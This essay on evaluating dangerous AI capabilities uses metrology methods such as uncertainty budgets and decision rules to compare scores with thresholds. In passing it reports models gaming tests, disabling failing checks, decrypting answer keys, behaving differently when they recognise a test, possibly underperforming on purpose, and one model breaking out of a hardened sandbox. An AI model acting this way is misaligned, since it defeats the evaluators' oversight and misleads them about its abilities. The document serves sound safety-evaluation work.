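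The effect on cyber tests can be much larger. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the leading models' horizon rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure may be extrapolated, because AISI reported in May that the longest task in the set would take a person 12 hours. Still, no model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

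AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra computing power. A computing budget that reveals most of an older model's ability may be too small for a newer one, so using the same budget for both can make progress look slower than it is.

Better tools can matter as much as bigger budgets. Claude Opus 4.5's scores differed by almost 10 points between two scaffolds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites earlier METR work in which elicitation mattered much more than model version on some agent tasks. Good elicitation also takes staff time. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds for two models in its time-horizon study and put less work into the others. Some of the measured difference between models could therefore come from how much work went into each model's scaffold.

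None of these gains came from fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so evaluators of those models need to test fine-tuning directly.

### Leaked questions, cheating and lenient graders

A model can score higher than it should if it saw a test's questions during training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. The company suspected that exposure to old flaws had inflated the results. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

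OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and Sol scored 11.5%. Astra's 61-point drop does not isolate the effect of the leak, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit and the two scores may treat partial progress differently. Comparing old and new flaws of similar difficulty under the same scoring rule would give a better estimate.

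Evaluators can sometimes work out the maximum inflation by counting the affected tasks. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* summarizes a test with 1,266 problems. The model came across leaked answers to nine of them. On two others, it worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Even if it would have failed all 11 without those answers, having them raised its score by less than 1 percentage point.

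Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and it can be hard to spot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives examples of models searching for benchmark answers online, disabling checks that would fail, and finding solution files that the evaluators left in the test environment. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model was not supposed to know how many of five candidates worked. Some intermediate versions inferred from a label containing "single_true" that exactly one did. OpenAI found this by reading transcripts, and the score alone would not have revealed it.

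If an evaluator has people check a sample of the grading, it can correct for a lenient grader. Let a be the share of correct answers that the grader passes and b the share of wrong answers that it passes. The corrected score is then:

(observed score − b) / (a − b)

If the invented developer's grader passed every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, correcting the observed score of 0.62 would give 0.58. The correction adds uncertainty because a and b are estimated from a limited sample. The correction also requires a reliable standard to check against. OpenAI is retiring a DNA-design test partly because its "correct" scores come from another AI model. A tested model could do well by copying that model's mistakes.

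The prompt that scores best during tuning may do so partly by luck on particular tasks, so the International Network suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, then using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. If the invented developer used only 25 of its 100 tasks for the final test, a score of 0.62 would have a standard uncertainty of 0.097, twice the 0.049 it had with all 100. The Network notes that the number of tasks in each set matters more than the percentages, so the developer would do better to write extra tasks for tuning and keep its original 100 for the final test.

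### When a model recognizes the test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. A model that recognizes a test of harmful behavior usually looks safer than it is. In a capability test, it might try harder, underperform or perform about the same.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on behavior. In one group of experiments, researchers inserted thoughts about being tested into the reasoning of freely downloadable models and found little effect on benchmark behavior. In another, reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions. The paper also cites a study in which models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, which is somewhat reassuring for the invented developer, whose test measures capability.

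*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers explicitly told 35 open models that they were being tested. This improved weak models' performance on capability tests and worsened that of strong models trained to follow instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that an effect it measured on a small model will have the same direction on its best one.

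Evaluators also have difficulty telling when a model has recognized a test. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. They can ask the model afterwards, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the reply doesn't reveal whether the model recognized the test while answering. To estimate how recognition affects a score, evaluators need matched pairs of tasks, identical except for the clues that suggest a test. The average score difference within pairs gives the size and direction of the error, at least for those clues.

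Anthropic has handled models' recognition of tests in different ways. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model often recognized them as tests (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). For Claude Sonnet 5, it reported that the model remarked on being tested much more often, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Withholding a score prevents people from misreading it but also keeps outsiders from comparing models. Anthropic could instead publish the score with a clear warning.

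### From the test to real use

Even a perfectly scored test can overstate or understate how capable a model is in real use. Test tasks usually come with clear instructions and a definite end, while a real project requires people to choose goals, notice mistakes and recover from them. Anthropic's red teamers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A test that experts run can therefore overstate how much the model would help a novice.

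Tests can also understate what people could achieve with a model. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that agents may fail because of a refusal, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated users) or an infrastructure fault unrelated to the ability being tested. A person working with the agent could get past the obstacle and let it continue. The paper recommends small, open-ended tests that allow this kind of help for finding the most a model can do. They estimate average success poorly because the samples are small and the help varies.

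*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure how much more harm people can do with a model than with conventional tools. This is closer to what the invented developer cares about than the model's own score of 0.62. That score may overstate the added harm if a search engine is nearly as useful as the model, or understate it if the model helps with the one step that usually stops people.

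### Estimating the gap that remains

A developer that has worked hard on elicitation still has to estimate what it missed. One method is to plot the score against effort and see whether it is still rising. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the largest budget as:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and they treat anything below 1 as weak growth. Evaluators can get both scores from the same runs by recording when the model solved each task.

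Suppose the invented model had solved 61 tasks after using half its budget and one more by the end. The slope would be 3.3 points, which would put the score at about 0.65 with ten times the budget if the line stayed straight. But this estimate depends on a single task, and with only 100 attempts, one late success is enough to exceed the 1-point cutoff. The developer would need repeated attempts to tell a slow rise from a plateau.

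A flat curve of performance against effort can be misleading because it covers only the kind of effort that the evaluators increased. The model may have run into a time limit, lost track of earlier work, or needed a tool it didn't have.

A second team can look for methods that the first one missed. OpenAI and SecureBio both gave GPT-6 Astra virology questions from SecureBio. Without refusals, OpenAI's result would be about 60%, close to SecureBio's 57.8%. This suggests that neither team's setup was much better than the other's, but both could have missed the same technique. The comparison would be more informative if the second team had more time, different expertise and no knowledge of the first team's methods until it had finished.

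Developers can also use older models to estimate how far a new model's score understates its capability. For each older model, they can compare the score at release with the best score anyone later achieved with the same model on the same tasks. The average gain is a starting estimate for the new model, and the variation between models shows how uncertain that estimate is. The estimate will probably be too low if newer models benefit more from extra effort, or if people stopped working on the older models once replacements came out.

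Finally, the developer can ask specialists for structured estimates. Each specialist studies the evidence and privately writes down a most likely gap and a range. They then compare their reasons and revise their estimates. Suppose the hypothetical developer's panel settles on a gap of 0.05, with a 90% range from 0 to 0.12. The score a serious attacker might get from the model would then be about 0.67, but it could be as high as 0.74, which is above the threshold of 0.70.

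OpenAI already surveys experts for a related purpose, and the views of 14 outside experts helped set its thresholds for several new biology tests. A panel on elicitation could share the developer's blind spots, especially if all its members work for the developer. The developer can test the panel by asking it to estimate elicitation gaps that the developer has already measured in older models.

### A number, a lower bound or a caveat

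Evaluators disagree about how to report the remaining gap. OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities", and AISI uses the same term for a score on a curve that is still rising. With this wording, evaluators don't have to guess about untried techniques. A lower bound is enough when a model has already crossed a threshold, because better elicitation could only strengthen that conclusion.

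A lower bound is much less useful for showing that a model is below a threshold. "At least 0.62" is compatible with a true ability of 0.65 or 0.95. The true ability may also be below 0.62, because luck, leaked questions or a lenient grader may have raised the score. For the invented test, allowing for sampling error alone gives a one-sided 95% lower limit of about 0.54. OpenAI's card describes its results as a lower bound but warns a few pages later that its ExploitBench results may be inflated.

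A lower bound leaves open how much more capable a model might be, so a numerical estimate is more informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy under which evaluators should extrapolate their elicitation effort to the resources that attackers would have. It scored the policy at 75% rather than 100% on this point, partly because the company hadn't described those resources in enough detail. If the company stated them, readers who expect better-funded attackers could adjust the estimate.

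The main objection to a number is that it can seem more reliable than it is. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains ranging from almost nothing to about 12 points, depending on the benchmark, and a new technique could make any past record irrelevant. A developer would also have an incentive to choose a small number.

The remaining option is a caveat, such as Anthropic's remark that problems with the helpful-only version modestly reduced its confidence. Caveats are appropriate when nobody has a reasonable basis for a number, and they can cover problems that can't be expressed on the score's scale. But "more elicitation might reveal greater capabilities" is true of almost every evaluation, so readers learn little from it.

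When a developer claims that a model is below a threshold, it seems best to give a number wherever there is some evidence for one, as long as the developer includes a wide range and describes the assumed attacker. The hypothetical developer could report a gap of 0.05, with a 90% range from 0 to 0.12, for an attacker with ten times its computing budget and several months to improve the prompts. If it had not tried fine-tuning, it should say so separately rather than widen the range by an arbitrary amount.

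## Combining the errors in an uncertainty budget

The invented developer now has estimates for four errors in its score of 0.62. Sampling contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.049, the choice of prompt 0.04 and the choice of grader 0.03. Its specialists also think a serious attacker would get a score about 0.05 higher. To compare the score with the threshold of 0.70, the developer has to combine these into one estimate with one uncertainty.

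Physical laboratories once had no agreed way to combine errors either. An international survey on the question in the late 1970s drew replies from 21 of 32 national measurement laboratories. Nearly all 21 wanted a common procedure, but they didn't agree on which one. The Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement eventually provided one, and its main text is now JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008).

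### The method, with a flagpole

UKAS, which accredits British laboratories, teaches the method with an example in *The expression of uncertainty and confidence in measurement* (2024). Someone stands 7 metres from a flagpole and measures an angle of 37° to the top.

The first step is to write the measurement equation, which shows how the result depends on the inputs. Here the height is the distance multiplied by the tangent of the angle, or 5.28 metres. The equation also needs a term for the scatter between repeated measurements. The term's expected value is zero, so it adds uncertainty without changing the result.

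Each input then needs a standard uncertainty. A Type A estimate comes from the statistics of repeated observations. In the flagpole example, repeated measurements give a standard uncertainty of 0.05 metres. A Type B estimate comes from anything else, such as an instrument's specifications, earlier measurements or experience. The distance could be wrong by up to 0.1 metres and the angle by up to half a degree, and nobody knows where in those ranges the errors lie. UKAS treats every value in such a range as equally likely and divides half the width of the range by √3 to get the standard uncertainty. The divisor is √6 for a triangular distribution, which is used when values near the middle are more plausible, and about 2 for a published 95% interval.

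Type A and Type B describe how people obtained an estimate, not whether the error is random or one-directional. For example, a strict grader causes a one-directional error, but a developer can make a Type A estimate of it by measuring how much scores vary between several graders.

If a laboratory knows about a significant bias, it should correct the result and include the uncertainty of the correction in the budget. JCGM calls it "scientifically unsound" to widen the uncertainty instead of correcting the result.

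The uncertainties may be in different units, so each needs a sensitivity coefficient, which is how much the result changes when that input changes by one unit. One extra degree adds about 0.192 metres to the flagpole's height. Multiplying each standard uncertainty by its coefficient gives 0.043 metres for the distance, 0.055 for the angle and 0.050 for the scatter. If the errors are unrelated, the combined standard uncertainty is:

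u(combined) = √( Σ cᵢ² uᵢ² )

Here uᵢ is the standard uncertainty of input i and cᵢ is its sensitivity coefficient. The flagpole's combined uncertainty is 0.086 metres.

The last step is to multiply the combined error by a coverage factor, k, to get a range that probably contains the true value. If the combined error follows a bell curve, k = 2 gives about 95% and k = 2.58 gives 99%. The flagpole is therefore 5.28 metres tall, give or take 0.17 metres. UKAS notes that a higher percentage may be appropriate when safety is at stake, but it objects to laboratories exaggerating their inputs as a "safety factor". With exaggerated inputs, the range would no longer be a true 95% range, and readers couldn't tell how much caution the laboratory had already added.

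Sensitivity coefficients also matter in AI tests when a developer corrects for a lenient grader. In the earlier example, correcting for a grader that passed 10% of wrong answers gave a score of 0.58. If the 10% came from a check of 100 wrong answers, its standard uncertainty is 0.03. Its sensitivity coefficient is −0.47, so it contributes 0.014. The correction also raises the sampling uncertainty from 0.049 to 0.054, because it stretches the scale slightly.

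### The budget for the invented test

The invented developer hasn't found a bias like that in its grader, so its measurement equation is a simple sum:

Y = S + P + G + E

Y is the share of all tasks like these that a serious attacker could get the model to solve, and S is the observed score. P and G are corrections for the developer's choice of prompt and grader. The developer doesn't know whether these choices raised or lowered the score, so both corrections have an expected value of zero. E is the elicitation gap. Every sensitivity coefficient is 1.

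The developer has to define E as the gap between an average sensible prompt and the attacker's best methods. If it instead measured the gap from the prompt it happened to use, the budget would count some of the variation between prompts twice.

The specialists' estimate of the gap had a 90% range from 0 to 0.12. For the budget, the developer simplifies this by treating the gap as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.10. The correction is the midpoint, 0.05, and the standard uncertainty is 0.05/√3, or 0.029.

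| Source of error | Basis of the estimate | Correction | Standard uncertainty | Share of combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Type A, from 100 tasks | 0 | 0.049 | 41% |
| Prompt | Type A, from several prompts | 0 | 0.040 | 28% |
| Grader | Type A, from several graders | 0 | 0.030 | 16% |
| Elicitation gap | Type B, from specialists | +0.05 | 0.029 | 15% |
| Combined | | +0.05 | 0.075 | 100% |

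The corrected score is 0.67, with a range from about 0.52 to 0.82 at a coverage factor of 2. The Guide reserves the term "confidence interval" for results whose uncertainties all come from Type A estimates. The estimate of the elicitation gap is a judgement, so the developer should call this range a coverage interval.

The developer can also calculate the chance that the true value is above 0.70. Assuming a flat prior, it draws a bell curve centred on its estimate, with the combined uncertainty as the standard deviation, and finds the share of the area under the curve that lies above 0.70.

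| Errors included | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Chance of exceeding 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.62 | 0.049 | 5% |
| Sampling, prompt and grader | 0.62 | 0.070 | 13% |
| All four | 0.67 | 0.075 | 35% |

A developer that reported only the sampling error would therefore put the chance at 1 in 20, when its own evidence and judgement imply about 1 in 3.

The range should be slightly wider if the developer tried only a few prompts and graders, because its estimates of their variation are themselves rough. The usual adjustment starts by calculating the effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how much data supports the combined uncertainty:

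ν(effective) = u(combined)⁴ / Σ( uᵢ⁴ / νᵢ )

For a Type A estimate, νᵢ is the number of observations minus one. Laboratories often treat a Type B estimate as having infinite degrees of freedom, so its term drops out of the sum. With three prompts and three graders, the formula gives about 19 effective degrees of freedom. The coverage factor then rises from 2 to about 2.15, and the range becomes 0.51 to 0.83.

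### How much depends on the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap has the smallest standard uncertainty in the budget but the largest effect on the conclusion, because correcting for it moves the estimate towards the threshold. The correction alone would raise the chance of exceeding 0.70 from 13% to 33%, and the uncertainty about the gap adds another 2 percentage points.

| Assumed gap | Corrected score | Combined uncertainty | Chance of exceeding 0.70 |
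|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.070 | 13% |
| Evenly between 0 and 0.05 | 0.645 | 0.071 | 22% |
| Evenly between 0 and 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.075 | 35% |
| Evenly between 0 and 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.090 | 59% |
| Evenly between 0 and 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.111 | 74% |

The shape of the distribution matters much less. A triangular distribution between 0 and 0.10 gives 34%. Treating the specialists' original 90% range as a bell curve around 0.05 gives 35% again. The developer should therefore spend its time working out the average gap rather than choosing a distribution.

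The table also shows why JCGM objects to replacing a correction with a wider uncertainty. If the developer left the score at 0.62 and treated the whole gap as extra uncertainty, the chance of exceeding the threshold would be 19% instead of 35%. Doing so would mean assuming that the attacker is as likely to do worse than the developer as to do better, which is implausible.

If a developer publishes these alternatives, readers can choose their own assumption. The developer could also publish the average gap at which the model would be equally likely to be above or below the threshold, which is 0.08 here.

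### Errors that move together

The simple formula assumes that the errors are unrelated. When they aren't, the Guide adds a term for each pair:

u(combined)² = Σ cᵢ² uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ uᵢ uⱼ rᵢⱼ

The second sum covers each pair of inputs once. The correlation, rᵢⱼ, runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the two errors are unrelated.

In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms, then connects them in series. If the standard is slightly off, all ten are off in the same direction, so their total resistance has an uncertainty of 1 ohm. The formula for unrelated errors would give only 0.32 ohms.

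The same thing happens when a developer averages ten tests that all use one AI grader. If the grader's general strictness contributes an uncertainty of 0.03 to each test, it still contributes 0.03 to the average. Treating the ten errors as unrelated would reduce this to 0.009.

In the invented test, the prompt and grader errors might be correlated if the same AI model wrote the prompt and marked the answers. If the two errors always moved together, the combined uncertainty would rise from 0.075 to 0.090, and the chance of exceeding 0.70 would rise from 35% to 37%. If they always moved in opposite directions, the chance would fall to 30%. Doubling the assumed gap has a much larger effect than either correlation.

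People can rarely measure such correlations well. When possible, it is better to add the shared cause, such as the grader's strictness across all ten tests, to the equation as a separate input. The remaining errors are then less correlated, and readers can see the shared cause.

### When to simulate instead

The formula uses the size of each error but ignores the shape of its distribution, and it treats the measurement equation as roughly a straight line over the range of plausible inputs. When either simplification is too inaccurate, the developer can use Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each input from its distribution, puts the values through the equation and records the result. After perhaps 100,000 repetitions, the share of results above 0.70 is the estimated chance of exceeding the threshold.

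JCGM recommends checking the formula against a simulation and treats the simulation as the standard when they disagree. For the invented budget, both methods give 35%.

The formula is inaccurate when one error is very lopsided. Suppose there is an 80% chance that attackers find nothing better than the developer did, and a 20% chance that somebody finds a technique that adds 0.25. The average gap is still 0.05. The formula gives a 40% chance of exceeding 0.70, but the correct figure is 30%, because the model is unlikely to exceed the threshold unless the new technique turns up. The formula replaces these two distinct possibilities with a single smooth curve, which may often be a worse description of elicitation.

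The formula can also give ranges that include impossible scores when the measured score is near 0 or 1. With a score of 0.93 and the same assumptions about the prompt, grader and gap, the range would extend to 1.11, above the maximum score of 1. Simulation helps only if the developer uses distributions that keep the score between 0 and 1.

Some ways of combining scores also need simulation. In a pilot evaluation of AI applications, NIST (2025) scored risks from 0 to 10 using prepared prompts, red teaming and tests with ordinary users. In its three published examples, the overall score equals the highest of the scores from these three methods. The highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high, and the formula doesn't account for this. NIST says it is still developing ways to capture uncertainty and carry it through to the final score.

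### No unit and no reference standard

A critic could say that uncertainty budgets belong in physics. Laboratories can trace a length back to the definition of the metre through a chain of comparisons, but there is no standard unit of bioweapons knowledge, and no reference model whose true ability anyone knows. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accepts much of this, describing current methods of measuring AI risk as generally lacking standardisation, repeatability and precision.

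However, measurement science does have quantities that depend on an agreed procedure. JCGM includes among these Rockwell C hardness, which laboratories measure by pressing a diamond cone into a material with a force of 1,471 newtons. A success rate on tasks written to published rules could have a similar status. Laboratories also agree on reference conditions, such as a temperature of 20°C for measurements of length. AI evaluators could likewise agree on the number of attempts and the computing budget.

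This answers only part of the objection. Developers use different private tasks, so a score of 0.62 from one company isn't comparable with 0.62 from another, however careful their uncertainty budgets are. A fixed, freely downloadable model could serve as a check. If its score moved between two versions of a test, evaluators would know that the test had changed, but not which version was closer to the truth.

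The invented budget doesn't need a universal unit because the developer set its threshold on the same scale as its score. Most real thresholds are described in words, and a budget for the score doesn't cover how well the score matches the description.

### Errors that interact

The invented equation adds the effects of the prompt and grader. Messing found that the two can interact, so the effect of changing both may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

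The developer can estimate this interaction with a pilot that tests every prompt with every grader, then give it its own line in the budget. An interaction of 0.03 would raise the combined uncertainty only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.081, but the developer cannot know the interaction is that small without the pilot.

An evaluator can also measure the combined effect of several errors without separating the causes. JCGM describes laboratories that burn coal to find its ash content. The temperature affects the result through chemical reactions too complicated to put in an equation, so a laboratory repeats the whole test over several days and uses the variation between results. An AI evaluator could ask several teams to build the whole test setup independently. The variation between their scores would include interactions that nobody had thought of, but the evaluator would have to remove the separate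 prompt and grader lines from the budget to avoid counting those errors twice.

### Invented precision

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the budget lists an opinion about elicitation next to a calculation about sampling and gives both to three decimal places. Readers may then trust the total more than they would trust the opinion alone.

The usual reply is that Type A estimates can be rough too. The standard deviation from ten observations has an uncertainty of about 24% of its own value, and a good judgement may be more reliable than a few repetitions. A developer that leaves the gap out is also making a judgement, because its calculation is the same as if it had assumed a gap of zero, which is one of the least believable values for most dangerous-capability tests.

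The reply is right about omission, but that doesn't make the judged figure accurate. An experienced laboratory may have years of records of how its thermometers drift, but AI developers have few comparable records of how much attackers later improved on their tests. The 35% depends on a stated assumption, so the alternatives, from 22% to 59%, should appear beside it. UKAS advises giving uncertainties to no more than two significant figures, and one would be enough for the chance of crossing this threshold.

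No formula prevents a developer from choosing a conveniently small gap, and JCGM acknowledges that the quality of a result depends on the "understanding, critical analysis, and diligence" of the people who produce it. But the budget would at least list the gap on its own line, where an outside reviewer could challenge it. The same assumption might never appear in a verdict based only on expert judgement.

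### A test that measures the wrong thing

Even a perfect budget covers only the uncertainty in the quantity being measured, such as the success rate on all tasks like these. If those tasks have little to do with making a weapon, the range from 0.52 to 0.82 may be correct but irrelevant. UKAS tells laboratories to ask, "Am I actually measuring the quantity that I thought I was measuring?"

Chemists can sometimes correct for this problem. To measure a substance in a complicated mixture, they often have to extract it first, and some of it stays behind. They run the method on a reference material with a known concentration, calculate the share they recover, and use it to correct later results. The AI equivalent would be a set of models whose real danger was already known. No such set exists, and no one should create one by letting people try to build weapons.

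Uplift studies with safe substitute tasks can provide some evidence of how scores relate to danger. Until a developer has such evidence, it should not add a line for "relevance of the tasks" to the budget, because no one could say whether its value should be 0.02 or 0.50. The developer should instead state the doubt in words and make a more cautious claim about danger.

### Verdicts and ratings

The Guide covers quantities, but many results in evaluation reports are categories, such as a grader's pass or fail on an answer or a developer's placement of a model above or below a threshold. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) propose a way to extend the Guide to the categories that machine-learning systems produce. A standard deviation makes no sense for a choice between "forest" and "water" on a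 satellite image, so they assign a probability to each possible category.

They suggest several ways to reduce these probabilities to one figure. A common one is normalised entropy, which is 0 when one category is certain and 1 when all are equally likely:

H = −Σ pₖ log(pₖ) / log K

K is the number of categories and pₖ is the probability of category k. In the invented test, the developer could report a 65% chance that the model is below the threshold and a 35% chance that it is above, which gives an entropy of 0.93. If the developer counted only sampling error, the chances would be 95% and 5% and the entropy would be 0.29. For two categories, the probabilities are easier to understand than the entropy. The entropy is more useful when there are several categories, such as OpenAI's risk levels, because it is a single figure.

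Bilson and colleagues also show how to carry the probabilities into later calculations. A risk report could then calculate the risk for a model above the threshold and for one below it, and weight the two by 35% and 65%. If the developer passed on only the verdict "below", later calculations would omit the 35% probability that the model is above the threshold.

An AI grader is a classifier, so it could give a probability that each answer is correct. The developer could add up these probabilities instead of counting passes, which would preserve the uncertainty about borderline answers. This works only if answers rated at 70% are correct about 70% of the time, which the developer would need to check against human marking.

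Ratings on a scale are also difficult to combine with other errors. Cancer stages have an order, but the difference between stages I and II need not equal the difference between III and IV. The same is true of the 0-to-4 scale on which Anthropic's biology experts rated usefulness. For such scales, Bilson and colleagues list the median and the interquartile range, which spans the middle half of the ratings, as suitable summaries. The standard deviation isn't suitable, so a developer can't combine the spread of expert ratings with the sampling error in a score by adding their squares, and should report the two separately.

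### What to add up and what to state separately

An error belongs in the sum if its effect can be expressed in the score's units and someone can justify a range for its size. The developer should describe any other error next to the result.

| Error | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks, prompt and grader | Add to the sum |
| Known bias in the grader | Correct the score and add the uncertainty of the correction |
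| Elicitation gap for methods with some track record | Correct the score and add the uncertainty of the correction |
| Methods that nobody tried, such as fine-tuning | State separately |
| Deliberate underperformance | State separately, with the smallest effect that the checks would have caught |
| Relevance of the tasks to real danger | State separately |
| A broken scoring program or a copying error | Fix it and rerun the affected part |

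UKAS keeps mistakes such as software faults out of the budget because they are not part of normal measurement. An evaluator should likewise test a scoring program that may be broken, rather than widen the uncertainty interval to allow for it.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to list the sources of uncertainty they considered, which ones they excluded, and why. The list of exclusions is particularly useful for a threshold claim. In the invented case, a reader who sees "0.67, from 0.52 to 0.82" could easily assume that the range accounts for fine-tuning, which the developer never tried.

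No list can include an error that nobody has recognised. JCGM gives an example from comparing mass standards, where laboratories usually assume that gravity is equal for both objects. But steel and platinum-iridium standards differ in size, so their centres of gravity are at slightly different heights, where gravity is slightly different. Ignoring this causes an error of about 3 micrograms, roughly as large as the standard uncertainty of the whole measurement.

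Specialists found that error because they understood the physics and had compared many standards. AI evaluators have had much less time to find the errors in their own measurements. The invented developer should therefore describe 0.075 as the combined uncertainty from the four sources in its budget, rather than as the total uncertainty about the model.

Listing more sources of error in an uncertainty budget shouldn't count against a developer. JCGM points out that the most accurate laboratories often list more sources than industrial laboratories and still report a smaller total uncertainty, because they have studied and corrected each one. Readers who compare only the widths of the final ranges would favor the developer that omitted the most sources.

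## Comparing an uncertain result with a capability threshold

The hypothetical developer's corrected score of 0.67 is below its threshold of 0.70, but given its uncertainty budget, there is about a 35% chance that the true value is above the threshold. The developer can report the model as below the threshold only if it accepts that chance of being wrong. Laboratories make similar decisions when they check, for example, whether waste water contains too much mercury, and JCGM published a guide to such decisions in 2012.

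The guide calls for a decision rule, a written statement of how people will allow for uncertainty when they compare a measurement with a limit. They should choose the rule before they measure. Otherwise the developer could see its 0.67 and then pick whichever rule lets the model pass.

### Three decision rules

The developer can mistakenly declare a dangerous model below the threshold, which JCGM calls a false acceptance, or fail to clear a model that is below it, which is a false rejection.

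Under simple acceptance, the developer compares the score with the threshold and ignores the uncertainty, so 0.67 passes. For a result very close to the threshold, the chance of a mistake is about 50%. Laboratories that use this rule therefore usually cap the uncertainty as well. In one JCGM example, inspectors of measuring instruments require twice the standard uncertainty to be at most a third of the largest error allowed for the instrument.

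Under guarded acceptance, the developer subtracts a safety margin, called the guard band, from the threshold and clears the model only if its score is below this reduced threshold. A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the chance of a false acceptance at or below 2.3%. UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) includes examples in which the laboratory directly chooses the highest acceptable probability of false acceptance. If the invented developer chooses 5%, its guard band is 1.64 × 0.075, or 0.12, and the model needs a corrected score under about 0.58. The correction for elicitation adds 0.05, so the developer could clear the model only if it had solved 52 or fewer of the 100 tasks, and it solved 62.

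Guarded rejection puts the guard band on the other side of the limit. JCGM gives the example of a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. With the same 5% chance of error as before, the hypothetical developer would declare the model above the threshold only if its corrected score exceeded 0.82.

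This table gives the chance that the developer would fail to flag the model under each rule, depending on the model's true value:

| Rule | Model goes unflagged if its corrected score is | True value 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded acceptance | Under 0.58 | 85% | 38% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Simple acceptance | Under 0.70 | Over 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| Guarded rejection | Under 0.82 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% | 62% |

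The calculation assumes that all errors vary from one test to the next, but a developer that misjudged the elicitation gap once would probably misjudge it again.

### What each mistake costs

Guarded rejection suits speeding tickets because fining an innocent driver is worse than letting somebody off who was doing 103. For dangerous capabilities, the missed danger is usually the worse mistake. JCGM leaves the choice of limits to policy, but once the developer has decided how much worse one mistake is than the other, the guard band follows. The developer should declare the model below the threshold only if the chance that it is above is less than:

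cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

| Cost of a missed danger, compared with a false alarm | Highest acceptable chance of being above | Guard band | Corrected score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | None | Under 0.70 |
| 4 times | 20% | 0.06 | Under 0.64 |
| 19 times | 5% | 0.12 | Under 0.58 |
| 99 times | 1% | 0.17 | Under 0.53 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 0.23 | Under 0.47 |

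Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a biological attack, so the values in the first column are hard to set directly, but they can be inferred from a decision. If the developer declared its model below the threshold when the probability of that was 0.67, it would be acting as if a missed danger were less than twice as bad as a false alarm. Few people would defend that judgment for a weapon that could kill thousands.

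The formula also assumes that every value above 0.70 is equally harmful. If harm rises gradually, a model at 0.71 is only slightly more harmful than one at 0.69, and the developer should weight each possible value by its harm.

Adding tasks would not by itself be enough to clear the model with an estimate of 0.67. Clearing it at 5% would require a combined uncertainty below 0.018, and the elicitation gap alone contributes 0.029. The developer would do better to investigate the gap. If further work showed that the gap was almost exactly zero, the estimate would return to 0.62. With 400 tasks, four prompts and three graders, the uncertainty would then be about 0.036, which is low enough to clear the model at 5%.

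### "Cannot rule out"

Several developers use something close to guarded acceptance without calculating a guard band. In August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI had only preliminary results, but it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It gave no probability, so outsiders could not tell whether "cannot rule out" meant a 5% chance or a 50% one.

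OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, after 25 days of uncertainty, the company concluded that Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI's wording sometimes separates a finding from a precaution. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company says it is "treating" three models as High for cybersecurity and biology, while none of them "reach" High for self-improvement. The distinction is useful, but OpenAI doesn't apply it consistently. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, it writes in one place that the model "reaches" the High level for biology and in another that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High". It adds that laboratory studies with people might still change the conclusion.

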